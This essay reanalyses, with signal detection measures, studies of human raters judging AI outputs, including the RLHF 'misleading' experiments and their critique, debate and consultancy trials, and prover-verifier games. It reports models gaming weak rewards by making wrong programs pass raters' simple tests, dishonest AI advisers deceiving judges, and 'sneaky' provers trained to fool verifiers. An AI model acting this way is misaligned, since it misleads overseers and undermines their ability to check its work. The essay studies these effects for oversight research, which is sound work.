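The estimates for the general reward used the published false-alarm rate from before training but not the one from after. Putting both into the whole-sample formulas contradicts the published rise in approval. After training, with correctness at 50.2%, an error rate of 48.2% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 70.2%, the hit rate (H) would be 73.6% and raters would have approved 72% of all answers. Under the same assumptions, they approved about 56% before training, so approval would have risen by 16 points rather than the published 9.4.

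This discrepancy can arise without an arithmetical mistake, because the approval and error rates are averages over all questions, while the false-alarm rate covers only the questions that both versions got wrong. Across all wrong answers, F must have started higher than 46.7%, ended lower than 70.2%, or both. The discrepancy is smaller for the task-specific reward, where the same substitution implies that approval rose by 8.5 points instead of the published 6.0.

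The table shows the results of each way of calculating the final rates. All the values of H, d′ and c are new estimates, as are the values of F calculated from approval. The correctness figure is assumed for the task-specific reward and approximate for the general reward.

| | Correctness | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task-specific reward, before** | 50% | 41.0% | 55.2% | 0.36 | 0.05 |
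| After, using the published F | 50% | 65.1% | 48.1% | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| After, using the change in approval | 50% | 62.6% | 45.6% | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| **General reward, before** | 52% | 46.7% | 64.6% | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| After, using the published F | 50.2% | 70.2% | 73.6% | 0.10 | −0.58 |
| After, using the change in approval | 50.2% | 63.7% | 67.2% | 0.09 | −0.40 |

The mismatch hardly affects d′. When about half the answers are correct, the error rate nearly determines the gap between H and F, and when H and F are both moderate, that gap nearly determines d′. But the estimate of c depends heavily on the method. For the general reward, c falls by 0.25 in one calculation and 0.43 in the other, so the size of the leniency shift is much less certain than the sensitivity estimates.

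The two starting rows show the same model with a false-alarm rate of 41.0% in one experiment and 46.7% in the other. The matched questions differed because they depended on which ones the trained model also got right or wrong. With about 100 wrong answers in each group, the 5.7-point gap is well within sampling error, and it is a quarter of the size of the paper's headline effect.

Wen and colleagues report the false-alarm rate for the matched wrong answers, but not the hit rate for the roughly 100 questions that both versions got right. That hit rate would settle most of this. Both versions argued for the same option on those questions too, so any change in H would come from the arguments or from the raters. Suppose H on those questions started at about 65% in the general-reward experiment. If raters had only become more lenient, it should have risen to about 84%, in line with the rise in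 F. If only the wrong answers had become more convincing, it should have stayed at about 65%. Those predictions are about three standard errors apart, so even this small sample could probably be enough to distinguish them.

The confidence ratings could answer the question more fully. Five levels of confidence give four points on each ROC curve, enough to check whether the bell curves are equally wide, but Wen and colleagues published the distribution of confidence only for wrong answers. After RLHF, raters approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, so the change was not limited to hesitant raters moving from "unsure" to mild agreement. The researchers warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities because they did not pay raters for reporting their confidence honestly, but an ROC curve needs only ratings that rank the answers consistently.

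### Whether ordinary RLHF was to blame

The discussion so far covers how people judged two sets of answers. Wen and colleagues also claimed that a standard RLHF pipeline causes misleading answers to emerge without anyone intending them.

To support it, they ran a control that rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer or, in the paper's second task, for writing a program that passed every test. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. F rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, since nothing had rewarded the model for improving them, and raters tended to answer "unsure". On the programs, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

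The control is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically make wrong answers more convincing, and that the choice of reward matters. It shows less about sensitivity, because more "unsure" answers mean more rejections, which lower both H and F. The smaller rise in F on the reading questions could therefore simply reflect stricter raters. The flat approval rate doesn't show whether raters changed either. If hit and false-alarm rates were only 14 to 18 points apart, as for the starting model, a ten-point improvement in correctness would raise approval by less than two points even with no change in the raters. Without the hit rates, the control's effect on raters can't be separated into changes in sensitivity and changes in leniency.

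Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025 and then published in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They had set out to build on the study, and while rerunning its code they noticed that their trained models each gave a single letter, either "A" or "B", as the answer to about 98% of questions. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

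The reason was in the code, which during training cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened stories to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases, it judged that they did not. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story. So for most questions, neither the model being trained nor the reward model had enough information to identify the right answer, but the model being trained could still raise its reward by sounding plausible.

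Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward experiment with several fixes. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story mattered for learning to answer correctly. But the reward did not climb while accuracy fell, as it had in the original run. This result fits poorly with their own summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text. The change of model or of prompts must have been enough to remove it, but they did not test those two changes separately. They also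 left the task-specific reward out of their repairs and did not repeat the human study.

The critique also covers the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect this encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect on raters.

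Wen's team replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate weak supervision, because people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text. Earlier studies of AI debate had also kept the passage from the judges. The team had never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit does not make the resulting deception intentional. They defended the shortened stories by noting that popular training software routinely truncates text and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents.

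The reply makes a fair case for using a weak reward model, but it is less convincing about why most of the story was hidden from the model answering the questions. It also does not answer two of the critics' objections: the paper never mentioned either restriction, and the judges in earlier debate research had help that this reward model lacked, including a tool for verifying quotations. "Standard RLHF pipeline" is therefore a poor description of the reading experiments. They are better evidence of what happens when training rewards persuasion and the model has little chance of finding the truth.

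The critique does not change the raters' error, approval and false-alarm rates, or the sensitivity estimates based on them, because the raters had the whole passage in front of them and knew nothing about how the model had been trained. The flaws in the training may help explain the estimates. A model that cannot identify the right answer will produce about equally good arguments for right and wrong options. Before training, a muddled argument may have been a useful clue that the answer was wrong. Once all the arguments sounded competent, raters had only their own three minutes of reading to go on. That would lower d′ towards what a hurried reader can achieve alone, which fits the 0.10 for the general reward but does not explain a d′ below zero.

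The model's habit of giving the same letter complicates the estimates of leniency. A rater who tends to pick option A when in doubt will look strict towards a model that always answers "B" and lenient towards one that always answers "A". If training changed the letter the model usually gave, some of the apparent shift in leniency could come from this preference. The two versions would also have agreed on few questions, so the approval and error rates would have depended mostly on the 50 mismatched questions. The published false-alarm rates avoid the problem because they come from questions on which both versions chose the same option.

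Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger of training on human approval. Carroll had already studied it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated user feedback and warned that such training gives a model an incentive to manipulate people who are vulnerable to it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers more direct evidence of the danger. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", the use of true statements to give a false impression. However, a satisfaction rating does not record whether the evaluator believed the response, so these results provide neither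 a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate.

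## Programs before and after RLHF

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters judged arguments about a long story and could do little except read. In the second task, raters judged programs, which they could also run, but they still approved far more wrong programs after RLHF than before. The two tasks used the same sampling, blinding and scoring, but different raters, rewards and pay.

### Ten students with ten minutes

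The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test. The starting model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small open coding model that the researchers had first trained to imitate reference solutions.

The team hired 20 people, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept ten after a trial round. It dropped people whose answers looked like ChatGPT's and people who were careless, such as those who gave a program test inputs in the wrong format and then marked the program as incorrect. Such carelessness lowers the hit rate, so the remaining raters were probably less inclined than the original 20 to reject correct programs. In the reading task, by contrast, the trial round had mainly removed people who agreed too easily.

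Each rater had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the program on them. Too few human judgments of programs existed to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how raters checked programs, and designed the reward to imitate them. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest official tests, the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. A program that passed only those two received the same reward as a correct one.

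### Pay that discouraged "unsure"

A fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. A rater who thought a program had an even chance of being correct could expect $5 from a fully confident guess, $3 from a 75% guess and $2 from "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure", but the scheme also discouraged 75%, because full confidence paid more on average for any verdict with more than a one-in-six chance of being right.

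Because "unsure" counts as a rejection, discouraging it tends to lower the criterion, c. Suppose raters can't decide about 20 of every 100 correct programs and 20 of every 100 wrong ones. If they answer "unsure", all 40 count as rejections. If they guess instead because of the pay, and guess "correct" half the time, H and F each rise by 10 percentage points, although the raters know no more than before. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoided this problem by leaving "not sure" answers out of its signal detection analysis.

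Raters' pay was the same for both versions of the model, so it would have made them more lenient towards both. Pay could contribute to a difference between the versions only if one left raters undecided more often. The extra guesses would then raise both H and F.

Raters earned the same for a right verdict whether they approved or rejected a program. With such pay, the best cut-off depends on how common correct outputs are, according to a standard formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. The researchers had balanced the sample, and about half the programs that raters saw were correct, so the best c was 0. If only 35% had been correct, a rater with the starting sensitivity estimated below would have earned most at a c of about 0.66, approving 42% of correct programs and 13% of wrong ones. But the share of correct programs was about the same for both versions, and raters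 did not know which version they were judging, so they had no financial reason to be more lenient with the trained one.

### More false alarms without more hits

After RLHF, the evaluation error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% and the approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely changed. If correctness stayed the same, wrong approvals rose by (14.4 + 14.3)/2 = 14.35 per 100 programs and wrong rejections by (14.4 − 14.3)/2 = 0.05, so nearly all the net increase in approvals came from wrong programs. The false-alarm rate (F) therefore rose while the hit rate (H) stayed flat, which points to a loss of sensitivity.

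Calculating d′ requires the share of programs that were correct, which the paper shows only in a chart. Chandna and colleagues, critics who reran part of the study, tested the released starting model on their best reconstruction of the APPS test set. The model solved 35% of the problems, which they describe as similar to the original result. The table uses 35% as the assumed share of correct programs both before and after training. The values of H, d′ and c, and the F of 51.7%, are new estimates.

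| | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 29.6% | 65.5% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| After, using the change in approval | 51.7% | 65.4% | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| After, using the published F | 47.9% | 58.4% | 0.26 | −0.08 |

The last two rows differ because, as in the reading task, the published false-alarm rates cover only the problems that both versions got wrong. Combining those rates with the overall error rates implies that approval rose by 9.4 points, not the published 14.3.

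Sensitivity falls by 0.58 in one calculation and 0.67 in the other. The fall in c is much less certain, at 0.29 or 0.15. The larger figure is probably closer to the true value, because it fits the published rise in approval. It also doesn't depend much on which of the two published false-alarm rates is taken as representative. Working backwards from the final rate of 47.9% gives an initial rate of 25.8% and a fall in c of 0.30.

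Changing the assumed correctness makes little difference. At 30%, d′ falls by 0.54 using the change in approval and by 0.62 using the published F. At 40%, it falls by 0.63 and 0.71, respectively. The fall in c ranges from 0.27 to 0.31 using the change in approval and from 0.13 to 0.17 using the published F.

A change in correctness during training could matter more, but for leniency alone to explain the published changes, correctness would have had to drop by about 19 percentage points, from 35% to 16%. Nothing in the paper suggests a drop that large.

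If the raters had only become more lenient, H should have risen to about 84% when F reached 51.7%. Even approving a random share of the programs they would previously have rejected would have raised it to 76%, but the estimate is 65%. Lowering the cut-off until approval rose by 14.3 points would have increased errors by about 5 points. Errors, however, rose by 14.4 points. On a typical set of problems, the raters ended up making more mistakes than if they had rejected every program unread, which would have been wrong 35% of the time.

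The drop in c (0.29) was half the drop in d′ (0.58), as it would be if only the wrong programs had become more convincing. The lower c therefore does not show that raters relaxed their standard.

### Wrong programs that passed the raters' tests

The raters' own tests may explain this. A correct program already passes any valid test, so rewarding the model for passing easy tests does little to make its correct programs look better. But that reward can make wrong programs look much better, because they no longer fail the first test a rater tries.

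Suppose a hypothetical rater approves 65% of the programs that pass a few simple tests, whether or not they are correct, and 10% of those that fail. If 35% of the model's wrong programs pass, the rater's false-alarm rate is about 29%. If training doubles that share to 70%, the false-alarm rate rises to about 49%, while the hit rate stays at 65%. The rater uses the same rule in both cases, yet these invented figures come close to the published false-alarm rates and the estimated hit rates.

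Wen and colleagues describe cases that fit this account. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed a rater's first test, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests the rater wrote. One rater became completely confident in a program after it passed four tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the official ones. The paper does not report how often this happened across the whole sample.

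To check that the reward resembled human judgment, the researchers compared it with the raters' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters. The verdicts' correlation with actual correctness was only 0.49, so passing two easy tests predicted raters' approval better than correctness did. With 35% of programs correct, the starting rates in the table imply a correlation between verdicts and correctness of only about 0.35, so the published 0.49 may come from a different set of judgments or from the graded confidence ratings.

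The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, and scored higher on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. Wen and colleagues give the example of a puzzle that asks whether rearranging a list of 1s and −1s can make a chosen stretch add up to zero. The starting model's program put the main logic in a short function called "check", which looked only at the two ends of the stretch, and raters easily found the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and a running total, with no helper function. Raters resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

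Training also removed some of the warning signs that raters looked for. One task was to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program checked the banknotes of the two previous customers, even at the front of the queue, where there are none. According to Wen and colleagues, raters easily rejected the program because this lookup would crash. In Python, though, it wraps around to the end of the list. The program is actually wrong because it searches for change only among the last two customers' notes and keeps no running count. The raters were right to reject it, but their reason could also have led them to reject a correct program. The trained model's code no longer contained this lookup.

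These changes could have affected correct programs too. Removing suspicious-looking lines should raise the hit rate H, while tangled code should lower it if raters reject what they can't follow. The paper measures readability only for wrong programs, so these two effects may have cancelled out and left the hit rate flat.

If the trained model had only learned to make its code look more professional, H should have risen along with F. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that pattern when language models judged code with superficial changes that did not affect how it worked. Favourable changes led the models to approve more of both the correct and the wrong code. The students approved more wrong programs but not more correct ones.

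The raters do not seem to have put in less effort after RLHF. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. This is some evidence against leniency, since laxer raters might check less, but the flat hit rate is better evidence. Someone can check just as carefully and still accept a program on weaker grounds. A rater whose first test fails also has less reason to write another, so the extra 18 seconds may simply reflect programs that took longer to fail.

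One result fits greater leniency somewhat better than lost sensitivity. After RLHF, raters approved more wrong programs, and most of the increase was at 75% confidence rather than 100%. Lowering the cut-off for approval would add hesitant approvals like these. But a few passed tests could also add them, because they are some evidence that a program works but not proof. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and rarely felt sure that a program had no bugs. The 75% ratings also mean that raters were not simply maximising their pay, because full confidence would have earned them more on average.

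### A small sample and shortened problems

The main weakness is that there were only ten raters. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs, a split that would occur about 2% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. The paired t-test gave p = 0.049, which corresponds to a 95% interval from almost zero to about 29 points if the average rise was about 14 points.

As with the reading task, the paper does not report whether the researchers reweighted each rater's errors before this test. If they did, leniency alone could explain about 5 points of the rise, and the evidence for lost sensitivity is weaker than the p-value suggests. If they used the raw rates, leniency would explain only about one point, because half the sampled programs were correct.

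Under the same rough assumptions about sample size as in the reading task, the fall in d′ is 2.3 to 2.6 standard errors, depending on the calculation. The change in H has a standard error of about 7 points, so H could have risen or fallen modestly even though it looks flat. If raters had only become more lenient, H should have risen by 18 points, which would be harder to miss. Lost sensitivity is the best explanation, but another ten raters could produce a noticeably larger or smaller effect.

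Matching the problems controls for less here than it did in the reading task, because one program can crash at once while another fails the same problem by mishandling a rare input. F may therefore have risen because training replaced obvious mistakes with subtle ones, without disguising any particular mistake. Replacement and disguise would both make the remaining mistakes harder for raters to catch, but only disguise would show that the model had learned to conceal its errors.

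The training setup limited the length of both problem descriptions and programs, which may also have affected how the programs looked. Chandna and colleagues suggest that these limits may have encouraged dense code and led the model to add extra branches for conditions that the text missing from the descriptions might have contained.

The reward directly favoured passing easy tests, which is enough to explain why wrong programs passed the raters' tests. The two limits might still have strengthened this effect, because a model given only part of a problem is less likely to solve it but may still handle the two simplest cases. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model without the limits, so nobody knows how much of the rise in F the limits caused.

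Part of the explanation could be checked without hiring more raters. Wen and colleagues have released the trained programming model as *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and the starting model is also public. Running both on the same problems would measure how often each model's wrong programs pass the two simplest tests, replacing the assumed 35%. If that share hardly differed between the models, the raters' tests could not explain much of the rise in false alarms.

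## Advisers assigned to argue for right or wrong answers

Estimating hit rates for Wen and colleagues' raters required assumptions about how often the models were right. Experiments on "consultancy" largely avoid such assumptions, because the researchers control how often the adviser argues for the correct answer. They randomly assign a single adviser to defend one of two possible answers, and a judge hears the argument before picking an answer. Siding with an adviser who defends the correct answer is a hit, and siding with one who defends the wrong answer is a false alarm. H is therefore the judges' accuracy with honest advisers, and F is 100% minus their accuracy with dishonest ones.

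Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers defend opposite answers before the same judge. Judges usually do better in debates. The second adviser may help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which would be a gain in sensitivity. But a lone adviser also makes whichever answer they defend look better, and the second adviser may only cancel that effect.

### Judges who could not read the story

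Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them student debaters, who served as both judges and advisers. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens and came from the harder part of QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. Judges never saw the story, only the advisers' arguments, with short quotations that the software marked as genuine. They could ask questions for as many rounds as they liked, but each round slightly lowered their score.

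In 96 consultancies with human advisers, judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, and dishonest advisers deceived them 40% of the time. The hit rate appears only in a chart, but if half the advisers were honest, it must have been 88%, because judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest advisers and 74% overall. That gives a d′ of about 1.43 and a c of about −0.46. Chance could have made the split slightly uneven. The d′ would be 1.60 if 45% of the advisers were honest and 1.31 if 55% were.

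GPT-4 played the adviser in another 76 consultancies. Judges were right 74% of the time when it was honest and 87% of the time when it was dishonest, so H was 74% and F was 13%. That gives a d′ of about 1.77 and a c of about 0.24. The positive c means the judges leaned towards disbelieving GPT-4.

Michael and colleagues conclude that consultancy works less well as advisers become more skilled, since accuracy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people, the more skilled advisers. H and F suggest a narrower conclusion, because human advisers tripled F but also raised H by 14 points. They clearly won more agreement, whether they were right or wrong, since the difference in c is 0.70, or about three standard errors. It is much less clear that they made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, since the difference in d′ is 0.34, or less than one standard error.

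GPT-4 argued badly in both roles. About a quarter of what it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 2% for human advisers, so its case was often weak even when it was honest. When it was dishonest, judges could sometimes catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to supply evidence for the other answer.

Because half the advisers were dishonest, judges would have been most accurate with a c of 0. By the standard formula for the best cut-off, their actual c with human advisers would have been ideal if those advisers had been right about two-thirds of the time, and their c with GPT-4 would have been ideal if it had been right about 40% of the time. A general habit of trusting advisers can't explain both results, so the quality of the arguments probably mattered more.

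### What a judge with no lean would have scored

Comparing debate with an unbiased judge who has the same sensitivity as the judges in the consultancies shows how much of debate's advantage comes from cancelling the adviser's pull. For an unbiased judge, c is 0, so H is Φ(d′/2) and F is 1 − Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x), the inverse of the z-transform, is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. This judge is right Φ(d′/2) of the time, whether the adviser is honest or dishonest. Only debate accuracy above that level counts as better discrimination.

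With human advisers, judges who discriminated equally well but had no lean would be right about 76% of the time, which is Φ(1.43/2). Judges reached 84% in 154 debates between people. Removing the lean would therefore account for about two points of debate's ten-point advantage, and better discrimination for the other eight.

The judges' lean toward accepting the adviser's answer barely lowers their accuracy, because the extra hits nearly offset the extra false alarms, but it has a much larger effect on how often dishonest advisers fool them. Without the lean, dishonest advisers would have fooled the judges 24% of the time instead of 40%. In debates, where one side is always dishonest, judges picked the wrong answer 16% of the time, so removing the lean would achieve about two-thirds of the drop from 40% to 16%. An overseer who mostly fears approving a wrong answer could therefore get much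 of the benefit of debate from a stricter judge, though that judge would also reject more correct answers.

The eight-point gain in discrimination is also uncertain. The raw gap between debate and consultancy was significant (p = 0.04), but 96 consultancies give only a rough estimate of d′, and the gain over an unbiased judge is about 1.4 standard errors. With GPT-4 as the adviser there was no gain, since judges scored 78% in 87 debates between two copies of GPT-4 and an unbiased judge would have scored 81%.

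### A larger study with stronger AI advisers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version of the experiment with AI advisers. They hired 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. As before, the questions came from the harder part of QuALITY and the judges could not read the story. The overall error rates imply that about half of the judgments were made in consultancies. Wen and colleagues later used the human judgments from this study to train one of their reward models.

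GPT-4-Turbo played every adviser. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the most persuasive. Consultancies and debates both ran for three rounds with at most 900 words from the advisers, so debate had no advantage in length. Each judge questioned the advisers in some sessions and only read a finished transcript in others. Questioning the advisers made no difference to accuracy in debates. Overall, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

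Khan and colleagues show the results for honest and dishonest advisers only in a chart, but we can estimate ranges for H and F from their analysis of the judges' mistakes. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those mistakes, the judge failed to draw key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 13%, an honest adviser chose poor quotations. Dishonest advisers were therefore involved in between 74% and 87% of the mistakes. If half the advisers were honest, F was between 33% and 38%, and H was between 89% and 94%. The upper ends of both ranges are more likely, because in 14% of mistakes the judge trusted a dishonest adviser who had offered no plausible evidence. Those cases could overlap with the 74%, but the description suggests that most did not.

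The table gives both ends of this range. The hit rate for human advisers, both rates for GPT-4-Turbo, and all the values of d′, c and the unbiased scores are new estimates.

| Adviser | H | F | d′ | c | Unbiased judge, one adviser | Actual debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (Michael and colleagues)** | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 | 76% | 84% |
| **GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues)** | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 | 81% | 78% |
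| **GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues), low end** | 89% | 33% | 1.66 | −0.38 | 80% | 88% |
| **GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues), high end** | 94% | 38% | 1.88 | −0.64 | 83% | 88% |

Debate beat the unbiased judge by five to eight points here, or two to three and a half standard errors if every judgment were independent. This is the best evidence in either study that debate improves discrimination. But as with the human advisers, most of the drop in deception came from removing the bias.

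The size of the excess could change if the two bell curves are not equally wide or the questions are not equally hard in both formats, as the calculation assumes. The calculation also uses pooled rates, which understate d′ when judges differ in leniency. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied far more with dishonest advisers than with honest ones. Some of that variation must be chance, since each judge met only about 11 dishonest advisers, but some judges were probably more trusting than others. If their cut-offs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, an unbiased judge would have scored 82% to 85%, and the excess would shrink to between three and six points.

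Both teams asked judges for probabilities instead of a simple choice, so reanalyzing the raw data could test the assumption about the curves' widths and, if each person made enough judgments, the effect of pooling.

### Two sides of the story

Even a real gain in discrimination may not come from the advisers arguing with each other. A judge in a debate also hears a case for each answer, and the second case may contain useful evidence on its own. A judge could instead hold two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and compare how convincing they were. If the two impressions are independent, the comparison doubles the distance between the curves but multiplies their spread by only √2. An unbiased judge would then be right with probability Φ(d′/√2).

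For the human advisers, this benchmark is 84%, the same as judges scored in real debates. For GPT-4-Turbo, it is between 88% and 91%, compared with 88% in real debates. So neither study shows that rebuttal helps beyond letting the judge hear both sides. Rebuttal might still help, because the benchmark is generous. Each debater had only half as much space as a lone adviser, and a judge's impressions of two arguments about the same question are unlikely to be independent. For the older GPT-4, the benchmark is 89% but judges scored 78%, so a second weak adviser seems to have added little.

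The judges' mistakes suggest that a second adviser helps by supplying evidence the first leaves out. Failure to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser played a part in 52% of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and in 74% of those in Khan and colleagues' study. A lone dishonest adviser can quote selectively and omit the passage that would expose the deception, but an opponent has every reason to quote it.

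If so, debate should help less when the judge already has the evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says debate succeeded on QuALITY because it brought out evidence from a passage the judge couldn't see. It also reports that a 2024 study found smaller gains in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard tests, where neither side had private information, and debate beat simpler methods on only one. Parrish and colleagues had earlier let human judges read the passage for 90 seconds and found no significant benefit from debate, according to Michael and colleagues. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage for three minutes, so an opposing argument might not have helped them much either.

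Wen and colleagues' raters had access to the text, but their d′ was only about 0.4 before RLHF, far below the 1.4 to 1.9 of judges who never saw the story but heard from a single adviser. The studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why. Verified quotations probably helped the judges a great deal, since a judge who can trust the quotations doesn't have to search thousands of words for the relevant passages. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate.

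### When advisers become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also varied the advisers' skill, mostly with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result for lone advisers as a growing tendency to agree with them. Greater leniency alone could produce this drop in accuracy. For example, a judge whose sensitivity (d′) stayed at 1.43 while its criterion (c) moved from −0.46 to −1 would drop from 74% to 67% accuracy.

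Persuasion also helped dishonest advisers more than honest ones. This could reflect lost sensitivity, but greater leniency could also produce it. If judges already believed nearly every honest adviser, H had little room to rise, so further leniency would raise F more than H. The levels of H and F would show which explanation is right, but they appear only in charts.

Human judges showed a similar pattern in a smaller test with two weaker advisers, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. The gap between judges' accuracy with honest and dishonest advisers was smaller than with GPT-4-Turbo. Because this gap equals H + F − 100%, judges agreed with the weaker advisers less often overall. The gap does not measure how well judges could tell honest advisers from dishonest ones.

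### Limits from overall accuracy

Two more recent studies with human judges report overall accuracies, which aren't enough to calculate H and F but still limit how much a lean could explain. The calculations below assume that each lone adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong and that judges chose between two answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. If the consultancy judges had a d′ that would give an unbiased judge 70.1% accuracy, they would have had to side with about 96% of honest advisers and 76% of dishonest ones to score only 60.0%. That would be a much stronger tendency to side with the adviser than in the QuALITY studies, so debate probably improved discrimination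 here too. The judges' own beliefs complicate the comparison, because consultancy lowered accuracy mainly among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges were right 48.75% of the time after a consultancy, so d′ was close to zero. A judge with no sensitivity scores 50% at any cut-off, so a lean can't explain this result, and removing one would not have raised accuracy. Accuracy after a debate was 57.61%, but these percentages fit samples of only 80 and 92 judgments, which would make the gap about 1.2 standard errors. The study's significant result (p = 0.028) is the rise from 41.3% before the debate to 57.61% after it. Because the judges started below 50%, even random changes of mind would have produced some of that rise.

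### Solutions written to help or to fool

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to be an honest or a dishonest adviser. They used school maths problems and two models from the GPT-4 family, a large "prover" that wrote solutions and a much smaller "verifier" that scored them. In each round, they first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then trained the prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Later verifiers were also trained on earlier provers' solutions, which made them harder to fool.

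The team then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. It wanted a verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject the sneaky prover's wrong ones, which closely matches a high H and a low F. But the team reported the results for people as overall accuracy in charts, so d′ and c can't be calculated from them. The table shows what the reported directions imply.

| Solutions people judged | Their accuracy as training went on | H | F |
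|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpful prover** | Rose | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Prover trained only for correct answers** | Fell | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Sneaky prover** | Fell | Not measured | Probably rose |
| **Prover trained only to convince the verifier** | No significant change | Unknown | Unknown |

Accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions is not the hit rate (H), because it covers both correct and wrong solutions. For each problem, the researchers tried to include one of each from the same prover. About a third of problems had only one kind, so between 40% and 60% of the solutions were correct. A rise in accuracy on such a mixture could come from greater sensitivity or from a less extreme cut-off. People also needed less time to label solutions correctly, so they didn't become more accurate just by working longer. The most natural explanation is that the solutions became easier to check.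 By the final round, though, people judged them only about as accurately as they had judged the original model's solutions, and the prover's gain over that model was that it solved more problems.

Training the prover only for correct answers made people slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The prover began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Such solutions would lower H if people reject whatever they can't follow, and raise F if they approve whatever they can't fault. The instructions may have added to the errors, because the study asked people to judge the solution itself but counted it as correct if its final answer was right. Someone following the instructions could have rejected a garbled solution with the right answer, which would lower H.

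This result also qualifies the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding correct programs made raters' confidence match the truth better. Kirchner and colleagues used the same kind of reward and got more correct answers, but people found them harder to check.

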